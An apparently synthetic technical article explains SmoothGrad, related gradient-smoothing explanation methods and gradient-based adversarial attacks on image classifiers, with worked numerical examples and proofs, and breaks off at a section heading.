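# SmoothGrad, SmoothHess and adversarial perturbations: gradients and curvature averaged over noisy inputs

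## Input gradients, saliency maps and adversarial attacks

SmoothGrad and SmoothHess are methods for explaining a neural network's output at one input. Both make many copies of the input, add random noise to each, and compute the network's gradient at each noisy copy. SmoothGrad averages the gradients to estimate how strongly each feature (each pixel, if the input is an image) affects the output. SmoothHess combines the gradients with the added noise to estimate how pairs of features interact to affect the output. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, and Torop, Masoomi and colleagues introduced SmoothHess in 2023.

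An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change the model's prediction. The standard ways of finding one use input gradients, which saliency maps also use to explain predictions.

### Logits, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier is trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class.

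Papers on explanation use "class score" for different quantities. It means the logit in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the probability in Liu, Du and colleagues' *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), and the log-probability in Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour's *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025). The choice of quantity can change the explanation, even for a classifier with two features and two classes. Suppose the logit of class A is 2x₁ − x₂, the logit of class B is −x₁ + 3x₂, and the input is (1, 0.5), whose correct class is A. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives with respect to the two features.

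| Quantity | Value at (1, 0.5) | Input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 1.5 | (2, −1) |
| Probability of A | 0.731 | (0.59, −0.79) |
| Log-probability of A | −0.313 | (0.81, −1.08) |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.313 | (−0.81, 1.08) |

The first feature affects A's logit twice as much as the second does, but the second affects A's probability more, because raising x₂ lowers A's logit and also raises B's. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the loss all lie along one line, but the logit's gradient does not. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they synthesised images to represent a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the other classes' logits.

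### The saliency map as a first-order coefficient

A saliency map is a picture of the input gradient, or of a vector derived from it, with one value per feature. Its justification is the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function f near x by

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is a small change to the input, ∇f(x) is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives.

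Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear model, in which the size of each weight measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. The first two terms of the expansion approximate a deep network near x with a linear model whose weights are the entries of the gradient. Small changes to pixels with large derivatives therefore affect the score most. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same chain-rule calculation used in training. For colour images, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

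Other work keeps the signs, and only this signed form indicates which way to move a pixel. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call both forms saliency. They also note that both can suffer from saturation, where a feature's derivative is near zero because the function is locally flat, even though a larger change to the feature would alter the prediction.

### Curvature, and why ReLU logits have none

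The Hessian measures the curvature that the linear approximation leaves out. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along single features, and its off-diagonal entries give pairwise interactions. The entry for features i and j is the rate at which the derivative with respect to feature i changes as feature j changes. For f = x₁x₂, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the off-diagonal entry is 1 and the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

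This definition is a problem for ReLU networks, which are very common in image classification. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and, except in the last layer, applies max(0, z) to replace negative results with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, the calculation is linear. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of convex polytopes (flat-sided regions) and computes one linear function in each. Inside a region, a logit's gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. At the boundaries the gradient can jump and the Hessian may not exist, but the boundaries have no volume, so the Hessian is zero "almost everywhere".

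Features can interact even when the Hessian is zero. For example, with inputs of 0 or 1, f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 only when both features are 1, which is a clear interaction. Yet its Hessian is zero at every point off the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. The interaction comes entirely from the crease along that line, where the Hessian is undefined.

The loss of a ReLU network does have curvature, because softmax and the logarithm are curved. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived it exactly:

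H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where p is the vector of class probabilities and the columns of W are the gradients of the logits. For the two-feature classifier this gives 0.197 times the matrix with rows (9, −12) and (−12, 16). Moving the input by (−0.06, 0.08) raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.474. The gradient alone predicts 0.448, and adding the Hessian term brings the prediction to 0.472. But the formula contains only the probabilities and the logit gradients at x itself. It carries no information about creases nearby, so a second-order model of the loss can still miss interactions of the kind in the example above.

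### Adversarial perturbations and their budgets

An attack may be untargeted, aiming at any wrong class, or targeted, aiming at a chosen one. To make "small" precise, researchers fix a budget ε, the largest size of perturbation the attack may use, and a norm in which to measure it. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4):

- the L1 norm adds the absolute values, giving 0.7;
- the L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5;
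- the L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value, 0.4.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest gradient attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss J by its linear approximation and asked which perturbation raises it most within an L-infinity budget. Each feature should move by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

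δ = ε · sign(∇J(x))

The L2 version, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L2" method, keeps the proportions of the gradient and rescales it to length ε:

δ = ε · ∇J(x) / ‖∇J(x)‖₂

In the two-feature classifier, A's logit exceeds B's by 1. With ε = 0.15, FGSM moves the input by (−0.15, 0.15), which lowers that lead by 1.05 and changes the prediction. The L2 version with the same ε moves the input by (−0.09, 0.12), which lowers the lead by only 0.75 and leaves the prediction unchanged. The FGSM perturbation is larger, with an L2 length of about 0.21, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it bounds.

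Projected gradient descent (PGD), described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), repeats the step. Despite its name, the attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss.

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point and take a step of size α along its sign (for an L-infinity budget) or along the gradient divided by its length (for L2).
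3. If the result exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point. For L-infinity this means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value; for L2 it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because their effects add up across input features. If a linear model has n input features and weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation that moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. The effect grows with n, while the change to each feature stays at ε. If every feature instead moves by ε in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical effect is only εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the aligned perturbation is nearly 390 times as effective. This is why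 a classifier can be steady under the noise that SmoothGrad adds and still fail under a much fainter attack.

Their 2014 experiments fit this account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper "maxout" network to 89.4%. After training on images with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel, the maxout network still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images.

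The evidence is less favorable to the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) exactly computes a network's linear regions along the path between an image and its FGSM counterpart. The two points lay in different regions, and the network was markedly less linear along this path than along one in a random direction. The gradient at x can still be a useful attack direction, but it does not accurately model the network over the whole perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that as the allowed perturbation size grew, the perturbations found by PGD correlated less with the gradient at the original image, and some had a negative inner product with it.

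### One derivative, two uses

The one-step attacks and the saliency map start from the same derivative. Liu and colleagues made the link explicit for the probability of the correct class, p(x). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇J(x) = −∇p(x) / p(x)

so the direction that raises the loss fastest is the signed saliency map of the probability, reversed. After rescaling to length ε, the reversed map is exactly the L2 attack. FGSM keeps only the signs of its entries. For a targeted attack the map of the target class serves without reversal, because the attacker wants that probability to rise.

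The identity between a saliency map and an attack's gradient does not always hold. A map of absolute values omits the signs that an attack needs. A map of the logit's gradient can point in a different direction from the loss gradient. In the two-feature classifier, a step of length 0.1 against the gradient of A's logit lowers A's lead by 0.45, while a step of the same length along the loss gradient lowers it by 0.5. PGD also follows gradients at a series of points, and the map at x reflects at most the first of them.

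SmoothGrad adds another difference, since it replaces the gradient at x with an average of the gradients at noisy points around x. Whether the two point in the same direction depends partly on how much the gradient varies near x. If it barely changes, they point in nearly the same direction. If it changes a lot, they may not, and an attacker who uses the gradient at x is then using a different vector from the one in the explanation.

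### Why raw saliency maps look noisy

Raw saliency maps of image classifiers tend to be grainy. They are brighter around the object than elsewhere, but they also highlight scattered pixels with no evident relation to it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still lists this as their drawback. Smilkov and colleagues attributed the grain to rapid fluctuations in the derivative. They added one sample of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image, then followed a straight line from the original to the noisy version. The two images look the same to a human, and the model classified every image along the line correctly. They plotted the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel, each as a fraction of the largest entry in the gradient. All three varied widely along the line.

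The plot covers one pixel on one path, so it illustrates the effect without measuring how common it is. But one would expect the effect in a ReLU network, whose logit gradients jump whenever the input crosses from one linear region to the next. Suppose that a logit rises by 0.003 as a pixel value increases by 0.001, falls by 0.001 over the next 0.001, and continues in this zigzag. The derivative is 3 or −1 at almost every point, while the logit climbs at an average rate of 1. An attacker who wants to lower the logit and can move the pixel by 0.1 should reduce its value. But at half of all starting points the derivative is −1, so a single gradient step goes the wrong way. Averaging the derivative over a neighbourhood wider than one zigzag gives the right direction. If the attacker can move the pixel by only 0.0001, the derivative at the point itself is nearly always the better guide.

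Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that such fluctuations are "essentially meaningless", but allowed that the maps might be faithful to the network. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) objected that nobody had rigorously verified this conjecture or the rival explanation from saturation. They replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with random pixels and trained a network on the result. Its saliency maps were not zero in that corner, even though the corner held no information about the class, and they concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful. The maps could still be faithful to the network, because a nonzero derivative means that the logit would change if those pixels changed, and this may well be true of a network that never learned to ignore them. A gradient measures how pixels affect the model, whether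 or not they are relevant to the task.

More recent evidence links the grain in raw gradients to the shape of the function the network computes. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their activation function, which ranged from a heavily smoothed ReLU to one close to the standard version. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet at two resolutions, with ten random seeds each, sharper activations gave grainier raw gradients on average. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour showed that differentiation exaggerates fine structure because it multiplies the height of each ripple in the function by the ripple's frequency, so a ripple 0.001 high can produce slopes as large as 1 if it oscillates fast enough.

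On this evidence, the fluctuations are real properties of the function the network computes, although many of them may have almost no effect on its predictions. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats as uncertain whether they encode features the model has learned. An attacker using small enough perturbations can exploit them either way.

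## SmoothGrad: the procedure and its settings

Computing the exact average of the gradient around an input requires integrating over all the input features at once, which is intractable for an image with thousands of pixels. Smilkov and colleagues therefore estimate the average by random sampling.

### The algorithm

To explain the score f of a chosen class at an input x:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a number of samples n.
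2. Make a noisy copy of x by adding an independent random number to each feature. These numbers come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Compute the gradient of f at the noisy copy. The class stays the same even if the network classifies the copy differently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n gradients, then average them feature by feature, keeping the signs.

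As a formula:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + δₖ), with δₖ ~ N(0, σ²I)

where δₖ is the noise in the k-th copy. The method leaves the trained network unchanged and needs n backward passes where a raw saliency map needs one. Smilkov and colleagues define f only as the score that decides the class, and used logits when they compared the maps of two classes.

The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) illustrates the effect of the two settings. Its gradient is (0, 0) when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and (1, 1) when it is above 1. At the input (0.4, 0.4), the sum is 0.8, so the raw gradient is (0, 0). As n grows, SmoothGrad approaches (q, q), where q is the probability that a noisy copy of the input has a sum above 1.

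| Noise level σ | Limit q |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 0.240 |

With σ = 0.2 and 50 samples, about 12 copies cross the crease, and the estimate typically differs from 0.240 by about 0.06. With 200 samples, the typical error is 0.03. More samples bring the estimate closer to its limit, which the noise level determines.

### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

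Researchers usually set σ as a fraction of the range of pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues tried several noise levels with the image classifier Inception v3 on five ImageNet photographs of gazelles, using 50 samples each. They thought noise of 10% to 20% of the range seemed to give a sharp map while keeping the structure of the image, but noted that the ideal level depends on the input. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for another classifier, VGG16, whose map settled at around 50 to 70 samples.

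These values have become defaults. The documentation of Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, recommends noise of about 20% of the input range, which means σ = 0.2 for inputs between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.4 for inputs between −1 and 1, so σ is hard to interpret without the scale of the inputs. Some users take fewer samples. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20, with σ = 0.1.

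With 20% noise, a usual setting, SmoothGrad averages gradients at points much farther from the image than many adversarial perturbations reach. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the noise has an L2 length of about 78. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.01 can move the same image an L2 distance of at most 3.9.

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that the recommended 10% to 20% noise moves inputs across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and significantly reduces accuracy. They hypothesised that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from near this boundary, where the function is steepest. On this account, the method both cancels small fluctuations and brings in information about a wider region, as in the crease example.

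A larger σ gives a more stable map that is less specific to the input. Sarpong and Commey describe this as a trade-off between locality and stability. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat a smoothed explanation as the explanation of a smoother surrogate function. They propose measuring how much faithfulness smoothing loses by the gap between the expected frequencies of the surrogate and the original network. Their framework does not single out noise levels of 10% or 20%.

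### The evidence from 2017

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, on the grounds that no ground truth exists for a saliency map. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and compared SmoothGrad with three other methods:

- the raw gradient;
- Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral baseline image to the input;
- Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at the ReLU units during the backward pass.

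SmoothGrad's maps consistently looked more coherent than those of the first two methods, meaning that the bright pixels fell more on the object and less on the background. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. The researchers also took images containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog, scaled each class's map to run from 0 to 1, and subtracted one from the other. SmoothGrad appeared to separate the objects best. Averaging over noisy copies also made the maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation look better.

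The researchers also tried adding noise to the training images. For Inception v3 and a small MNIST network, they compared all four combinations of training with or without noise and computing the maps with or without it. Each kind of noise made the maps cleaner, and using both gave the cleanest ones. However, training with noise produces a different network, so the cleaner map may accurately describe that network without revealing anything about the one trained normally.

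Visual evidence of this kind can show that SmoothGrad removes grain, but not that the smoothed map is more faithful to the model, because the grain may accurately reflect the model's behavior. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

Bykov and colleagues later measured both properties. They pasted MNIST digits onto random CIFAR photographs, so that only the digit carried information about the class, and scored how well each map's highest values fell within the digit's region. SmoothGrad raised this localisation score from 0.73 for raw gradients to 0.83. A faithfulness score, which correlates a map's values with the change in output when features are replaced, barely rose, from 0.341 to 0.347, with a standard deviation of about 0.16.

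### Display choices that change the vector

SmoothGrad produces a signed vector, but the image a reader sees has usually been processed further, and some of that processing discards information an attack would need.

**Absolute values.** Smilkov and colleagues found signed maps useful for MNIST, where the digits are always white, but absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet. They suggested that the sign of the gradient in ImageNet images depends on context. For example, brightening a ball's pixels may raise the score for "ball" against a dark background and lower it against a bright one.

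The result also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Suppose one pixel's derivative is 3 at half of the noisy copies and −1 at the rest, while a second pixel's derivative is 2 at half and −2 at the rest. Averaging first gives 1 and 0. Taking absolute values first gives 2 and 2, so the second pixel looks as important as the first even though its positive and negative derivatives cancel. Sarpong and Commey note that only the signed average is the gradient of a smoothed model.

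**Capping.** A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap they can make the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels the same value in a 224 by 224 image. An L2 attack would change these pixels most, but the capped map no longer shows how their gradients compare in size. Capping would not affect an attack like FGSM, which uses only the gradients' signs, as long as the map kept those signs.

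**Multiplying by the input.** Some methods multiply each derivative by the value of its feature. In a linear model, the product is that feature's contribution to the output. In the two-feature classifier, for example, the gradient of A's logit is (2, −1) and the input is (1, 0.5). The products are 2 and −0.5, which add up to the logit of 1.5.

For images, multiplying the gradient by the input usually makes the map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the photograph can create an edge in the map even when the gradient has none. A pixel with value 0 also gets a score of 0, so if black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. If black were −1 and white 1, the ball could appear, but any mid-grey pixels would score 0 instead.

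### AdaptGrad: keeping the noise in range

SmoothGrad maps stay somewhat grainy no matter how many samples are averaged. In the map for a photograph of a dog, Zhou and colleagues still saw specks around the dog's outline after 100 samples, when the map had almost stopped changing. They attributed the remaining grain to noisy copies with impossible pixel values. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, half the noisy copies of a black pixel have a value below 0. Training did not include such values, so the network's gradients there may have little to do with how it processes real images.

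To see how common this is, they applied SmoothGrad with 20% noise and 50 samples to 1,000 ImageNet images. About 12.6% of the sampled pixel values fell outside the valid range. Every image had some, which was inevitable with so many pixels per image. The 12.6% figure does not measure how much grain the out-of-range values cause.

Their solution, which Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptGrad*, published in its final form, gives each feature i its own noise level:

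σᵢ = dᵢ / z, with z = √2 · erfinv((1 + c)/2)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the feature's value to the nearer end of the valid range, erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and c is a confidence level. At the recommended c = 0.95, z is about 2.24, so 97.5% of the draws fall within dᵢ of the original value, which is slightly stricter than the nominal 95%. The rest of the procedure is the same as in SmoothGrad.

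For pixel values from 0 to 1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Pixel value | SmoothGrad σ | Draws out of range | AdaptGrad σ | Draws out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0.2 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 31% | 0.045 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 11% | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.22 | 2.5% |

A mid-grey pixel gets slightly more noise than under SmoothGrad, while a pure black or white pixel gets none. The derivative for a black pixel still changes from copy to copy because noise in other pixels affects it, but a large black background adds no noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that basing σᵢ on the nearer end of the range may leave more of the original gradient noise in the map. Raising c makes this worse because it lowers every σᵢ. Like σ, c has to be chosen empirically.

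Their 2024 experiments used three ImageNet classifiers and a sparseness score, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map's total value:

| Method | VGG16 | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.542 | 0.555 | 0.563 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.554 |
| AdaptGrad | 0.561 | 0.562 | 0.566 |

AdaptGrad scored highest on all three, though on ResNet50 it beat the raw gradient by only 0.003. SmoothGrad scored below the raw gradient each time. Bykov and colleagues had also found that SmoothGrad lowered sparseness on their digit images, from 0.63 to 0.53. When Zhou and colleagues combined each method with Integrated Gradients, AdaptGrad also beat SmoothGrad on an entropy-based score in five of six comparisons.

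These scores support the claim that AdaptGrad gives cleaner maps, but they are weak evidence that those maps describe the model more accurately, since a map can concentrate on a few pixels and still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such metrics assess an explanation only indirectly.

### SmoothDiff: expected derivatives instead of samples

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, address the computation that sampling requires. SmoothGrad needs many samples for a precise average, and they argue that people use too few in practice. Their method, SmoothDiff, works with the expected derivatives of the network's parts.

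In a ReLU network without constant shortcuts between layers, the gradient of a logit is a product of matrices:

W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁

Each W is a layer's weight matrix. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit (above zero) and a 0 for every inactive one. Adding noise to the input changes only the D matrices, so they cause all of the gradient's jumps. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* showed that in standard feedforward networks the correlation between gradients decays exponentially with depth, until the gradients resemble white noise.

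SmoothDiff uses automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing gradients, to break the expected value of the product into expected values for its parts. Only the non-linear units need special treatment. For a ReLU unit, the expected derivative is the probability that the unit is active under the noise. In the crease example with σ = 0.2, that probability is 0.240. A single backward pass that uses 0.240 in place of the unit's usual derivative of 0 or 1 gives SmoothGrad's limit, (0.240, 0.240), with no sampling error.

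With more than one layer, this kind of decomposition is generally an approximation, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only when the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose the noise gives u a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One unit computes max(0, u), and the next subtracts 0.5 from the result and applies another ReLU. The derivative of the final output with respect to u is 1 when u exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability 0.309, and 0 otherwise. The two units are active with probabilities 0.5 and 0.309, whose product is 0.154, half the correct mean derivative. The error arises because the second unit can be active only when the first is.

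SmoothGrad's sampling error shrinks as the number of samples n grows, but estimating each unit's expected derivative more precisely does not reduce the error the faster method makes by ignoring correlations. The size of that error depends on the network, so experiments are needed to tell which method gives the better map for the same amount of computation.

Hill and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 100-fold. A SmoothGrad map with 50 samples takes only about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient, so they are probably comparing their method with SmoothGrad runs that use well over 100 samples to reach similar precision. Someone who uses 20 samples would save less time by switching to their method, but might gain precision.

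*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) takes a related approach, using a formula to soften a network's on-or-off decisions instead of evaluating the network repeatedly. It also combines this softening with input noise.

### NoiseGrad: noise in the weights

SmoothGrad applies noise to the input, while NoiseGrad, a method by Bykov and colleagues, applies it to the network's weights. NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by a separate random number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1, computes the gradient at the original input x, and averages the gradients over several networks perturbed this way. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats a range of possible weights, not only the trained ones, as consistent with the training data. Multiplying the weights by random numbers samples from that range crudely but with little computation.

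Input noise and weight noise have a similar purpose, since both can bring the input and the decision boundary closer together. SmoothGrad averages the trained network's gradients at points around x, while NoiseGrad averages the gradients of many similar networks at x, and an attacker faces only one of those networks. NoiseGrad also never produces impossible pixel values, which is the problem that AdaptGrad addresses in SmoothGrad.

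Bykov and colleagues set the weight noise by its effect on accuracy, because there is no natural range to base it on. They recommend raising the noise until the network loses about 5% of its advantage over chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%, accuracy would fall to 86%. They found ten noisy networks sufficient. Their combined method, FusionGrad, adds noise to both the input and the weights, at half the usual level for each.

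On the digits with photographic backgrounds, NoiseGrad scored 0.835 for localisation and FusionGrad 0.844, against 0.826 for SmoothGrad. The methods differed more in robustness, measured by how much the map can change when the input changes slightly. SmoothGrad scored 0.059, NoiseGrad 0.022 and FusionGrad 0.015, where lower is better. In 2024, however, Zhou and colleagues found that NoiseGrad added considerable computation without improving the pictures much. On ResNet50, its sparseness score matched the raw gradient's to four decimal places.

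## The averaged gradient as the gradient of a smoothed function

As the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad approaches the expected gradient over Gaussian noise. This limit is the ordinary gradient of a different function. The smoothed function f_σ gives, at each input, the average value of f over noisy copies of that input:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

where E stands for the expected value. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, proved that

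∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)]

Averaging the gradients of f over noisy inputs gives the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ. With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is therefore an exact saliency map of f_σ rather than of f.

### Proof of the smoothing identity

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 for feature i and 0 elsewhere. The i-th entry of ∇f_σ(x) is the limit, as t shrinks to 0, of

E[(f(x + δ + t·e_i) − f(x + δ)) / t]

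At most points, the fraction inside the brackets tends to the i-th partial derivative of f at the noisy copy. The identity follows if the limit can move inside the expected value. For this it is enough that f is Lipschitz, which means that some constant L exists such that f never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Two standard theorems then complete the proof:

- By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere. A noisy copy lands on one of the exceptional points with probability zero.
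- The fraction never exceeds L in size, so the dominated convergence theorem allows the limit to move inside.

The logits of a ReLU network are continuous and linear on each of a finite number of regions, so they are Lipschitz, with a constant L equal to the length of the longest gradient in any region. Softmax and its logarithm preserve this property, so the identity also covers probabilities, log-probabilities and the cross-entropy loss. Each of these functions has its own smoothed version. For example, SmoothGrad applied to the log-probability gives the gradient of the average log-probability, which differs from the logarithm of the average probability.

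The identity can fail if f has jumps. Suppose f is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, like a classifier that outputs only a label. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad is 0 at every noise level. But the smoothed function rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its slope at x = 0 is about 0.4/σ.

It can also fail if the noise level depends on the input, as in AdaptGrad. For f(x) = x² and a pixel with value 0.25, the average derivative over AdaptGrad's noise is 0.5, but the derivative of the averaged function is about 0.6, because raising the pixel value also widens the noise. AdaptGrad's vector is still an average of gradients, but it is not in general the gradient of the smoothed function.

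With finitely many samples, SmoothGrad computes the exact gradient of the average of f over the n noise vectors drawn, which is a rougher function than the fully smoothed one. For a ReLU logit, this average is still piecewise linear. Each jump in the original gradient becomes n jumps in different places, each 1/n as large. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) proved that the sampled estimate is unbiased (correct on average for any n) and consistent (it converges as n grows). Their definition of a smoothing kernel excludes Gaussians because it requires the kernel to be zero outside some bounded region, but the Lipschitz argument above doesn't need this condition.

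The smoothed function f_σ depends on both the noise level and the noise distribution. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the perturbation distribution as one of the choices that define an attribution, and ask researchers to report it.

### A single ReLU unit

For f(x) = max(0, x), the average derivative is the probability that the unit is active under the noise, as in SmoothDiff. This probability is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed function itself is

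f_σ(x) = x·Φ(x/σ) + σ·φ(x/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density. Differentiating this formula gives Φ(x/σ) again, as the identity requires.

At x = −0.5, the function is flat and the raw gradient is 0. The smoothed values depend on σ:

| Noise level σ | f_σ(−0.5) | SmoothGrad limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.401 |

With σ = 1, about 31% of the noisy copies activate the unit. The raw gradient correctly describes moves smaller than 0.5, which don't change the output, while SmoothGrad also reflects larger moves that switch the unit on. As σ grows further, the limit approaches 0.5 at every x, so it depends less and less on the input.

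### The same vector from function values

The smoothed gradient can also come from the values of f alone. Write the smoothed function as an integral,

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(z) q(z − x) dz

where q is the density of the noise. Changing x moves the Gaussian and leaves f(z) alone, so only q needs differentiating. The gradient of q(z − x) with respect to x is q(z − x)·(z − x)/σ². Substituting δ for z − x gives

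∇f_σ(x) = E[δ f(x + δ)] / σ²

This formula averages the noise vectors, each weighted by the score it produces. It holds even for the step function, where it correctly gives a slope of 0.4/σ at the jump. Combining it with the smoothing identity gives Stein's lemma:

E[∇f(x + δ)] = E[δ f(x + δ)] / σ²

Torop and colleagues state the lemma for Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, where Σ⁻¹δ replaces δ/σ². They note that its right-hand side is useful when gradients are unavailable or require a lot of computation, because estimating it takes only forward passes through the network. SmoothHess is based on a second-order version of the lemma.

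Estimating the smoothed gradient from function values alone takes many more samples than averaging gradients. For a linear function with d features, SmoothGrad is exact after one sample. With n samples, the estimate from function values has a typical error of √((d + 1)/n) relative to the length of the true gradient, even after subtracting f(x) from every score, which reduces the error without changing the expected value. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, reducing the error to 10% takes about 15 million forward passes.

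Stein's lemma also shows a limitation of SmoothGrad. The noise vectors δ and −δ are equally likely, so the result depends only on the differences f(x + δ) − f(x − δ). If the score falls by the same amount whichever way a feature moves, that feature gets a value of 0, however large the fall. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the same property by Fourier analysis and consider it a problem, because they expect an attribution to reflect a feature's total contribution. It matters less to someone who wants to know which way to move the feature, since neither direction is better.

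### When SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient

When f is smooth, its Taylor expansion around x shows how the smoothed gradient differs from the raw one. Averaging over the noise removes every term of odd order, because positive and negative noise cancel. In the second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, different features have independent noise, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian average to zero. Each diagonal entry is multiplied by σ²/2. The sum of the diagonal entries is the Laplacian, written Δf, so the smoothed function is f + (σ²/2)Δf plus terms of order σ⁴ and above. Taking the gradient gives

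∇f_σ = ∇f + (σ²/2) ∇(Δf) + (σ⁴/8) ∇(Δ²f) + …

where Δ²f is the Laplacian of the Laplacian.

The Laplacian of an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) is zero, and that of a quadratic function is constant. In both cases every correction vanishes, so the expected SmoothGrad vector equals the raw gradient at any noise level. For example, f = x₁x₂ has the gradient (0.5, 1) at (1, 0.5), and averaging over noisy inputs does not change it. The simplest function for which the two differ is a cubic. For f = x³, the raw gradient is 3x² and the expected SmoothGrad value is 3x² + 3σ². At x = 0 with σ = 0.2, these are 0 and 0.12.

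SmoothGrad therefore differs from the raw gradient only where curvature varies. The first correction for feature i is proportional to the rate at which the total curvature, summed over all features, changes with feature i. In high dimensions this rate can be large even if each feature contributes little. If each of the 150,528 features in a colour image contributed 0.001, the correction at σ = 0.2 would be about 3.

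### Whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient

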